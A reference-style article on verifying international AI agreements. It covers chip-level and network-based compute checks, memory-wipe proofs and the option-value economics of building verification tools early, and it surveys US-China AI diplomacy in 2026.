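# Building AI verification tools early: option value and the risk of lock-in

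## What AI verification tools are and why their timing is disputed

AI verification means checking whether a state or company follows agreed rules on artificial intelligence, using evidence that does not depend on trusting the party being inspected. The rules might limit how large a model a developer trains, require safety tests before a release, or restrict how an army uses a model. The tools range from security features inside computer chips to programmes that protect whistleblowers. The field uses the term "verification infrastructure" for these tools together with the records, trained people, legal powers and institutions that make the checks possible. Much of the technical part does not exist yet and would take years to build, while AI changes within months. People therefore disagree about whether to build the tools now or wait until it is clearer what they will have to measure.

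AI verification is usually compared to arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, begin with a state that would accept limits on its own AI if its rivals did the same. If it cannot tell whether they have, limiting its own AI could put it at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse limits it would otherwise want.

### Compute, and why large-scale AI is open to inspection

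A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training creates or changes those numbers by running the model over data and correcting it many times. Inference runs the finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Both use compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in chips, chip-hours or FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication, and the size of a training run is commonly measured by its total FLOP. A compute threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, or a fixed level of chip performance, above which a rule applies. Several governments already have such thresholds in their rules.

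Compute appeals to would-be inspectors because it is physical. Anyone can copy code onto a small drive, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Few companies can design and manufacture those chips, which makes sales easier to trace, and a site with thousands of them needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. Baker and colleagues consider only this scale, defined as thousands of AI chips in use for multiple months. The limit spares universities and small firms from inspection, but it also excludes anything dangerous a developer can do with a few hundred chips.

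### Six approaches, at different stages of readiness

Baker and colleagues, several of them at the US research institute RAND, drew on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews to sort the options into six "layers". They say a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover each other's weak points. They claim that states could eventually verify compliance this way, after a good deal of research, in a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

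The first layer is inside the chip. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting up with unapproved software. Confidential computing isolates data while the chip works on it, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Such features could let a chip log traces of its own activity for later analysis, which would give a clearer view of what the chip did than any other layer. The supply chain is a problem because a government would have to trust that a chip from a rival's factory contains no back door, and it might have to replace inadequate chips.

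Two layers use separate devices attached to the chips. A network tap intercepts the data that chips pass to one another and checks it against what the operator declared. An analog sensor, such as a power meter, estimates how much work a data centre did in total. Physically secured chips then rerun parts of the declared work to check the results, and the declared work must add up to the sensors' total. Inspectors could fit some versions of both devices to chips already in use. But Baker and colleagues list unfinished tasks for these layers, including designing the taps and sensors, or finding suitable existing ones, and building tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

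The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They rely on people, have long precedents and need little new technology. How well they would work is uncertain, because whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the staff being interviewed can lie.

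Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, helps to distinguish tools that engineers can already use from those that exist only as designs. Confidential computing is already available in chips including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic went a step further in a demonstration where the parties inspected each other's code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Harack thinks others could apply the method at scale today. But all the parties were willing, so the demonstration gives little evidence about how the method would work with a party that means to cheat. Harack also doubts that current confidential computing would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

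For secrets that sensitive, he describes a system that is still at the design stage. A developer runs its computations on hardware that also produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. Later the developer brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The commitments show whether the data match those from the original run, and the inspector's tests then run on them in private. The tests must also be kept secret from the developer, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that has seen the test can train its model to pass.

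### Following one rule: no training run above X

A rule of this form already appears in a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, with the limits set in FLOP and the checks resting on tracking AI chips. Suppose, only for illustration, that X is 10^26 FLOP. The size of a run is

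FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak actually achieved × seconds.

A site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is below X. An inspector could therefore rule out a violation there for that period just by counting the chips. A site with 50,000 of these chips running at a realistic 40% of their peak would pass X in about 58 days, so the inspector would also have to know what the chips were doing.

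Baker and colleagues divide what an inspector needs to know into parts, some of which concern what the operator declares. If the operator reports a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the inspector needs evidence, for example from rerunning a sample of the training, that the reported code and data produced the model in question. The inspector also needs to know whether the run started from scratch or from an earlier model, because two runs that are each below X can together exceed it.

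The rest of the site's capacity also needs explaining. The operator may say that the other chips were answering customers' questions, which is inference and not covered by the rule. A ledger of chip-hours would help test this claim, but only if the inspector can judge how efficiently the chips were running. An operator that claims 20% of peak speed when the true figure is 40% has hidden half of its FLOP. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best efficiency a given workload could reach, and the corresponding power draw, as an open research problem.

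Devices at known sites will not find chips in places the inspector doesn't know about, whether the chips are in a secret data centre or scattered in small groups and linked over a network. Evidence of these chips has to come from sales records, satellite images, intelligence agencies, or whistleblowers.

If all of this works, the inspector knows that no run exceeded X operations. But Baker and colleagues point out that even a robust check of this kind leaves open whether the rule addresses the danger that prompted it. The match between what a tool measures and what matters in AI when the tool is used is called fit, and the dispute over timing is largely about how long fit lasts.

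### Build now, or hold back

Harack, who works with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues for starting at once. Governments and companies could set up a first round of checks with existing technology, but a more complete system needs "a few years of research, engineering, and policymaking". If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, that work has to begin before anyone needs the system. Baker and colleagues add that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led rival powers to cooperate fairly quickly, and that an AI disaster or near miss might do the same. Governments would then agree to limits if someone could check them, but that willingness may not last long enough to develop the tools. On this view, early investment determines whether states have a set of tested tools by then or only a few half-finished ones.

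An article on AI regulation in the National Law Review raises the opposite worry, warning that rules prescribing every technical safeguard "could quickly become obsolete as the technology changes". The warning is about legal requirements, but it extends fairly easily to devices. A security feature can take years to get from design into working data centres, and operators will be reluctant to replace the chips soon afterwards. If engineers design the feature to detect very large training runs, and the danger later comes from smaller runs or heavy use of inference, the money will have been spent on measuring the wrong thing.

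Instead of detailed rules, the article recommends general duties, such as having effective controls and submitting them to independent testing, because it expects these to stay relevant longer than instructions on how to construct a model. That is compatible with much of Harack's programme, whose first steps also use general-purpose technology. The disagreement is harder to resolve over commitments that are difficult to reverse, such as a particular chip design or a number in a treaty. An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), named "robust, adaptable verification methods" as a task for future research, alongside strong technical expertise inside governing bodies. It did not settle how adaptable a physical device can be.

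### The position in December 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on tools to pace automated AI development, that is, to slow the rate at which more capable systems arrive. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo interprets the letter as a call for verification technology, since neither the US nor China would slow down on the other's word. Amodo builds prototypes of this technology and so has an interest in that interpretation, but its reasoning does not depend on that interest. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects that are not slowing down. Reliable evidence that those projects were slowing too would let democracies slow down more.

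Verification tools might not do enough to reduce US reluctance to pace AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be sufficient and getting no clear answer. She attributes the reluctance more to anxiety about China, which makes people overreact to selective evidence, than to any measured gap in capability. If she is right, a good inspection report would have to overcome the same anxiety.

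Talks between the two governments have progressed but have not yet reached verification. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Shortly before the leaders met again, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet operational and that senior officials still relied on direct contact. The second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced a promise of "joint guardrails" from Trump, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details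 of them.

The meeting's one substantive commitment, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Bessent mentioned no way to check this, and it would be hard to do with the tools in the previous pages, because counting chips or FLOP doesn't show who approved a strike. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an AI arms control agreement very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

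US and Chinese researchers have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and ten colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods as complementary and varying in maturity, and they call for verification research that both sides can trust. They leave open which arrangements both governments would accept.

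The main development in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. As the National Law Review article points out, the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or require companies to publish what the auditor finds. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor and keeps the report private, outsiders still have to rely on much of the trust that verification is meant to replace.

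On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day they are to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from reaching digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". The board committees "will aim" to first review compliance by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum internal standards. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards for the audited controls.

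## Option value: when it pays to build before the need is certain

Governments may never agree to limit AI, and if they do, nobody knows yet what the limits will cover. Some of the money spent on verification tools today could therefore be wasted. Advocates of building early mostly accept this, but argue that a government needs the tools in hand to be able to choose later whether to use them. Economists call the value of being able to choose later, once more is known, option value. But they developed the concept largely to explain why people should hold back, so it supports building early less than it first seems to.

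### Why waiting can be worth money

Two papers from 1974 set out the idea independently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that someone wants to develop. Development can't be undone, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that if the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth in each use, even a risk-neutral owner should reduce the expected benefits of development to account for the lost option. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, called the same result the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible project too often.

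Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year, forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, expected sales are worth $2,200 in today's money, so building now brings an expected profit of $600. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, its expected profit is about $773 in today's money, or $173 more than if it builds now.

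The result holds only if the firm cannot recover the $1,600 once it has built and can still build a year later on the same terms. If a competitor would take the market in the meantime, the advantage of waiting shrinks or disappears.

### Options that someone has to buy

Verification tools don't meet the condition that the project can be built later on the same terms. The firm in the example already holds its option and gives it up by building, whereas a state has no option to verify an AI agreement until someone has designed, tested and made the tools. The state has to buy its option, so it is more like an investor who pays a small premium for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and who lets the right lapse if the share price falls. Dixit and Pindyck also cover this kind of case in projects with several stages, where finishing one stage gives the firm the right to start the next.

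How much the state needs to buy in advance depends on how long the tools take to develop and how long an opening for an agreement lasts. Andersson Sundén (2025), in *Why the Wrong Time for Disarmament Is the Right Time for Verification*, writes that the tools take years while openings last months. He develops methods for checking nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, so he has a professional interest in early funding, but he gives specific reasons. After the engineers finish a device, all parties still have to satisfy themselves that it does what its makers claim and nothing else, and agree on who supplies it and how to use it.

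AI verification tools have further to go. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues report that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification technology.

Waiting can therefore close off choices, especially since companies will meanwhile fill more data centres with chips that lack the features inspectors want. Building also closes off choices. There are so few specialists that spending a year on one kind of sensor delays work on other methods, and two governments that have written a device into an agreement may find it hard to agree on a replacement. Arrow and Fisher's warning about irreversible choices applies to both waiting and building, so wanting to keep options open isn't enough to decide between them.

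*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of three types of nuclear arms control agreement, recommends an initial, incomplete verification system for AI, with legal authorities and precedents that would let states close its gaps quickly if the political will arrives. Such a system is a smaller option than a full one because it costs less and commits states to less. But the precedents that make it quick to extend may also make states reluctant to replace it.

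### A simple model

One formula can hold these considerations together. It is this reference's own and does not come from the literature. It measures gains and losses against having no tools:

Net value of building now = p[fG − (1 − f)kL] − c

- p is the chance of a political opening, a period in which governments are willing to agree limits on AI if someone can check them.
- f is the chance that the tools fit when governments come to use them.
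- G is the gain if the tools fit, which includes the use of trained people, institutions and early records as well as devices.
- k is the chance that governments use the tools even though they don't fit, which is higher when a tool is hard to drop.
- L is the loss from relying on tools that don't fit, mostly because governments trust a check that misses the danger.
- c is the cost, including the other work that the same people and money would have supported.

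Suppose p = 0.2, f = 0.5, G = 40, L = 60, c = 1 and k = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not estimates. When an opening comes, the tools fit half the time, which contributes 0.5 × 40 = 20. The other half of the time they don't fit, and governments use them anyway in a quarter of those cases, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.25 × 60 = 7.5. Having the tools at an opening is therefore worth 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 on average. An opening has a one in five chance, so the expected benefit is 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.5, and subtracting the cost of 1 leaves 1.5.

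If the government waits until engineers have a better idea of what they need to measure, the chance of fit rises to 0.8, but the tools are ready in time for only 30% of openings. If the tools cost the same, the value at k = 0.25 is 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 60) − 1, or 0.74. Building now is better at that value of k, but waiting becomes better when k is high enough.

| Chance that governments use unfitting tools anyway (k) | Build now | Wait |
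|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.20 |

The two are equal when k is about 0.39. At k = 0 the tools are a pure option, which governments use if they fit and discard if they don't, and the most a builder can lose is c. At k = 1 the tools are a commitment, and building them early does harm on average. At the same cost, the tools are worth 6 units more as an option than as a commitment, so the advocates' argument depends heavily on governments being able to reject a tool that already exists.

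The chance of an opening, p, affects whether building now or waiting is worthwhile, but not which is better, because doubling p doubles the expected benefit of both. At k = 0.25, building now breaks even when p is 0.08, and waiting breaks even at about 0.11. Above k = 0.67, tools with an even chance of fitting make an opening worse than it would be without them, so the investment isn't worthwhile at any value of p.

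This comparison somewhat understates the value of waiting, because it counts the full cost whether or not an opening comes. Dixit and Pindyck's firm gains from waiting because it keeps its money if the price falls. If a government could likewise delay spending until an opening was in sight, the expected cost of waiting would drop from 1 to 0.2. At k = 0.25, waiting would then be worth 1.54, about the same as building now. But this assumes that a government starting so late would still have its tools ready 30% of the time. If the late start reduced that to 10%, waiting would be worth only 0.38. Andersson Sundén's contrast between years and months would suggest the lower figure, or something close to zero for a device that needs new chips.

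### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that politics alone determines p, but the tools probably affect it too. Fist and colleagues point out that countries often would not enter a nuclear arms control agreement until they were able to verify it. If working AI tools raised p from 0.2 to 0.3, building now would be worth 2.75 at k = 0.25, compared with 1.5.

It is disputed how large the effect could be. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, accepts that missing technology limited nuclear verification but holds that the main obstacles were political, both domestic and international. Panda and McKeon expect the same for AI. They still advise preparing the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely, which is consistent with a modest p and a low c. But if they are right, a good prototype is less likely to persuade governments to negotiate.

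G is also disputed, because not everyone thinks an agreement would be a gain. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) published an argument that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. On this argument, American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This is a strong objection to an agreement that nobody can check. If an agreement includes checks, the strength of the objection depends on whether they would catch the cheating. If they would not, the objection describes L quite well.

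R Street, a US think tank that favours limited government, has a broader objection. Its *AI Dialogue with China* recommends continuing to talk but avoiding binding commitments and "verifiable metrics that look like deliverables from a summit". For anyone who holds that view, G is zero or less and there is no reason to buy the option. The remark about summits also matters to people who do want an agreement, because k could be high if officials who need something to announce adopt whatever measure is available.

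The model also has only one opening and one decision to build, whereas a real programme could spend a little each year and change course as it learned. Such a programme might get some of the better fit that comes from waiting while keeping some of the readiness. The tools might also be useful without any international agreement, such as in the audits that the signatories of the White House accord have promised, in which case building would have some value even if p were zero.

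### The argument for "radical optionality"

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for paying for options in AI policy. Christoph Winter is the founding director of the Institute for Law & AI and teaches at Cambridge, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow at the institute (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, podcast notes). Their essay is about governments regulating companies at home. It doesn't call for verification between states, and they think an international treaty prohibiting frontier AI development would be bad policy. Their argument is still worth testing here because the case for early verification tools has nearly the same structure.

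They assume a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years, and they leave others to defend this premise. They concede that most of their recommendations would be redundant if progress levels off. The case for verification could rest on a weaker premise, since two governments might want limits on military or cyber uses of AI even if its effects fell well short of a new industrial revolution.

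Their next premise is that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what dangers it will bring or how best to deal with them. They treat this as a reason for governments to gather information and hire experts instead of writing detailed rules. They cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping in advance. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They add that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people usually expect. For verification, the premise supports training inspectors much more than designing a particular device. Uncertainty lowers f for anything specific, and the difficulty of changing course raises k.

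They also assume that a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. They compare it to nuclear weapons, which no one would leave to the market. This seems plausible for domestic oversight, but verification also requires each government to accept limits on itself and let a rival check them. A state could regulate its own companies strictly and still refuse that. To apply the argument to verification, an advocate has to replace this assumption with the claim that a political opening will probably come, and that claim needs its own evidence.

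The last premise is that building the capacity to govern AI takes years, so governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will start too late. This applies at least as much to verification as to domestic regulation, because verification devices take time to develop and both sides need to trust them.

From these premises Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping options open, provided that the measures don't hold back innovation. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, because a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over". In the model, a 5% chance of helping could mean p = 0.1 and f = 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, building is worth 1 at k = 0, so the argument works even with much smaller stakes than theirs,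 because only money can be lost. At k = 0.33 the value is zero.

Raising the stakes doesn't remove this problem. If AI matters a thousand times more than the model assumes, G is a thousand times larger, but L should grow as well, because false confidence about a transformative technology would be correspondingly more dangerous. The cost c then becomes negligible, and the sign of the result depends on f, k and the ratio of L to G. Enormous stakes are therefore a reason to worry less about waste, but not about governments using the wrong tool.

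Winter and Bullock consider a version of that worry, which is that regulators with new powers might start imagining problems to use them on. They reply that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that the measures they propose, such as reporting rules, safety tests and whistleblower protection, don't lend themselves to abuse. Both replies are reasonable for domestic policy, but no parliament oversees the United States and China together. They also deliberately don't recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself. In effect, they accept that an option with a large enough L may not be worth having, even when it would be useful in a real emergency.

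Fist and colleagues are similarly cautious in their recommendations. They want measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely, which keeps c down. They also rule out a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, which limits k and L. They believe verification technology meets these conditions, which is easier to accept for research and prototypes than for devices already running in data centres.

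### How likely is an opening?

Some of the most direct evidence against an opening for a treaty comes from people who want verification tools anyway. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a 2024 assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. They interviewed leading arms control negotiators and published the results as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that a treaty was a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it.

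The Harris brothers nevertheless urge the United States to get enforcement tools ready. They expect an AI accident to kill people eventually, and their example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and leaves two million dead. Trump would then meet Xi and would need to be sure that China had stopped, which Jeremie Harris says today's technology cannot confirm. Their advice is compatible with the negotiators' forecast about treaties, because a deal between leaders in a crisis is not a treaty. The p in the model covers any period in which governments would agree to limits if someone could check them, so the forecast doesn't make p zero. However, the brothers' disaster is only a scenario and gives no sound basis for estimating p.

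Others also see a crisis as the most likely route. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, who doubted before the September summit that the two governments would agree on concrete joint steps and said that progress "might also need some accident or crisis". If this is right, p and k are linked. Early tools would be most useful just after a disaster, but leaders who meet within a few days of one will have little time to ask whether a tool measures the right thing, so governments are likely to use the tools badly.

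Diplomacy has so far fallen short of an opening in this sense. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Analysts at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw signs of an opening for dialogue but warned against expecting a treaty from the September talks.

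Seth Center, who led the US delegation at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, recalls that the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage there. He says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that since then more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, China's leaders have begun to speak about safety a little more openly, and having several capable models of its own has made China more confident. He also thinks Beijing might be glad to let the Americans worry about safety while it sells its models around the world. His account suggests that p has risen since 2024, though from a low starting point.

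Openings may also come as several smaller agreements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years that leads to layered arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty. These modest agreements would be more likely than a single treaty, but each would achieve less. If p doubled to 0.4 while G and L both halved, building now would still be worth 1.5 at k = 0.25. If L stayed at 60, because a bad check on a small agreement could mislead governments as much as one on a large agreement, the value would fall to zero.

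## What early work buys: expertise, institutions and baselines

In the model, G is the gain from having tools that fit when governments come to use them. Part of that gain comes from the people an early programme trains, the organisations it sets up with powers to inspect, and the records it makes of which chips exist and how they have been used. Advocates expect these to stay useful after a particular device has gone out of date. If they do, early work could be worthwhile even when f, the chance of fit, is low. The evidence is better for some of these benefits than for others.

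### What engineers have learned by building

An operator might declare that its chips only answer customers' questions while secretly using some of them to train a model. It would have to store its training progress between steps. If an inspector could make the operator periodically wipe all its memory, and could be sure that nothing survived, the operator would lose that progress each time.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to confirm that a machine's memory has been wiped without trusting the machine. The inspector sends it a random starting value, from which it must calculate enough data to fill its entire memory. The calculation uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that can't be predicted without computing it, and each code depends on earlier ones. The inspector then asks for the codes at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.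 A machine that has stored the codes can reply in time, but one that kept something else in that space has to recalculate the missing codes. The engineers' processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so they designed the calculation to require at least 65,536 hashes to replace a missing code.

The first approach was far too slow. Most of the codes are intermediate steps that a cheat could recalculate too easily, so filling 130 GiB of memory meant computing about 2,000 times as many codes as would fit, which would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into blocks and working on them in parallel cut the estimate to 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers, not counting the disks. The disks then became the bottleneck. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged only 160 MiB per second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Filling 15 TB of disk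 space on a GB200 system at that rate would take over 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

Amodo Design does not report wiping a whole rack of servers, although 24 hours has circulated as the time this took, with more than 100 TB left unwiped. Its engineers ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist's computer, measured speeds on Nvidia's H200 hardware, and extrapolated. The 100 TB is an outside estimate that scales up the spare capacity in individual storage devices, where a dishonest operator might hide data. Amodo's engineers think they can get the unwipeable part below 1 GiB with a stripped-down operating system, but they have not yet dealt with the graphics drivers or the memory in network switches.

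The researchers also had to correct their first published times, because they had left out part of the security requirement. It is much better to find such a mistake now than in the middle of a negotiation. The work has raised the design question of whether data centres could keep their disks away from the computing trays so that inspectors can wipe the trays quickly. Companies are building data centres now, so the answer will be more useful if it comes early.

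Most of this knowledge would still apply if AI changed. The proof works the same way whether the chips run a chatbot or a robot, although the timings will change with the hardware. The need for wiping is less certain, because governments would have less reason to wipe anything if they became more worried about how people use finished models than about secret training.

Other skills could become outdated sooner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' recommendations, describes using power meters to tell training from inference. Training on many chips at once tends to produce large, coordinated peaks in power use, while inference uses power more steadily. Early evidence suggests that the two are easy to tell apart if the operator isn't hiding anything, but nobody knows whether the method works against an operator who disguises one as the other.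 The patterns could also change whenever developers change how they train.

Amodo makes a similar distinction between general tools, which can check several rules, and tools that serve a single claim. The firm is building a pilot system on a rack of H200 chips that intercepts network traffic and recomputes some of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a general design. The design records enough to identify each pass through a model, the chip that ran it and the time, and keeps this evidence separate from its interpretation. The same records could show that a site only ran inference or only ran approved models.

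Learning how tools fail may be the most durable skill, because it also applies to later devices. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of Nvidia H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to break verification methods. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes negative results too.

### Who has the expertise

Very few people have this knowledge. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The roughly 40 attendees mostly agreed on a first system to build, in which the operator declares its work and the inspector checks it using devices outside the chips and a secured set of computers that can send out very little data. They also found that small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could be nearly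 representative of the real system. However, the strictest security standards for encrypted network traffic might conflict with devices that read that traffic.

Cankaya described the field as tiny and short of talent and money, and reported that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification. The joint report by Shih and colleagues suggests that this has begun to change. Such a community matters because an inspection system needs experts on each side who can examine the other's devices. Training more American engineers would improve the devices, but Beijing would still have no experts of its own to judge whether they were safe to let in.

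Some of the necessary skills already exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) drew contributors from AI research groups as well as from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which have long experience of arms control. Knowing how to run an inspection or handle a disputed finding depends little on how AI models work, so this expertise would probably stay useful longest.

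### How long the tools take

Early training would matter less if engineers could build the tools quickly once governments asked for them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that most of the approaches they reviewed need years of research and development first. Their estimates, based on the literature and talks with experts, are rough and vary widely.

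| Approach | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips on site and install cameras | Possible at once, given access |
| Limits on data flow in and out of groups of chips | Probably minor changes to existing technology |
| Private tests of a model on secured chips | Basic versions soon, but perhaps too weak against a determined state |
| A secure processor beside each chip, in a tamper-proof case | Under two years to design and test one version, which could then go onto existing chips |
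| AI models that refuse to help break an agreement | A few years of work for current models, and perhaps extremely hard for later ones |

The two-year estimate for a secure processor counts working time, so the two years start only when someone funds the work. Two years after the report, IFP still considers no AI verification technology mature, and Harack's estimate for a complete system is still a few years. The estimates have hardly changed, as one would expect if few people were doing the work, and nobody has yet tested them with a well-funded effort. Scher and Thiergart's figures mostly cover engineering, so the time two governments need to accept a device has to be added.

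Scher and Thiergart list the projects that have to start early, including secure processors, data centres that both sides trust, chip tracking, protection of models against theft, and chips that can only do inference. If AI changes, some of these would stay more useful than others. A data centre that both sides trust could host almost any test, but a chip that can only do inference would stop being useful if the danger no longer lay in training, and Scher and Thiergart say agreements may later have to focus on inference.

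### Institutions that can grow

Mauricio Baker, who wrote the 2023 review of nuclear agreements and later led the study of six verification layers, recommends the incomplete first system described earlier, which states could extend quickly. A government with little political will might still accept a few inspections at declared data centres. If a crisis later makes it willing to do much more, it can extend existing powers, and inspectors who have been inside some sites can ask to see others. Without the first system, the government would have to write laws, hire inspectors and settle arguments about secrecy during the crisis.

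How much of this would survive a change in AI depends largely on how the first law defines its powers. If the danger moves from training to inference, a right to enter data centres and examine their records stays useful, but a government that can inspect only training runs above a certain size would need a new law.

An incomplete system keeps its value only if someone maintains it in the years when few people care. For example, in January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but IFP notes that it never finalised the rule.

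IFP's August 2026 report contains the most detailed plan for an institution. It recommends that governments act now only where a measure meets five criteria. As discussed earlier, the measure should have a low cost or clear benefits in any case, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that invites misuse. It should also target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally speed it up, and not systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries.

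Verification does well on the requirement to protect the cautious, because a country that can check its rival is less likely to fall behind by keeping its word. It could also be useful without a treaty. IFP suggests companies could use it to show one another that they had left dangerous virology data out of their training, without revealing the data they did use. Whether it would be safe from misuse depends on who runs it.

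IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. No organisation currently has a mandate to make sure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon. The consortium would decide which facts about AI work should be verifiable and by when, give grants to engineers, and advise US diplomats on what is feasible.

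It would also set up shared hardware for testing, because few research teams can afford any. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack over $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, and hopes that AI companies and cloud providers would donate much of the equipment. CAISI would need at least $84 million a year, but that would pay for all its work on AI.

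Prizes would come in two forms. The simpler ones would pay whoever solved a well-defined problem, such as distinguishing training from inference despite tampering, or making cryptographic proofs require less computation. IFP cites ZPrize as a precedent, an industry-funded competition that paid out over $4 million to make one kind of cryptography faster. Winners achieved average gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category.

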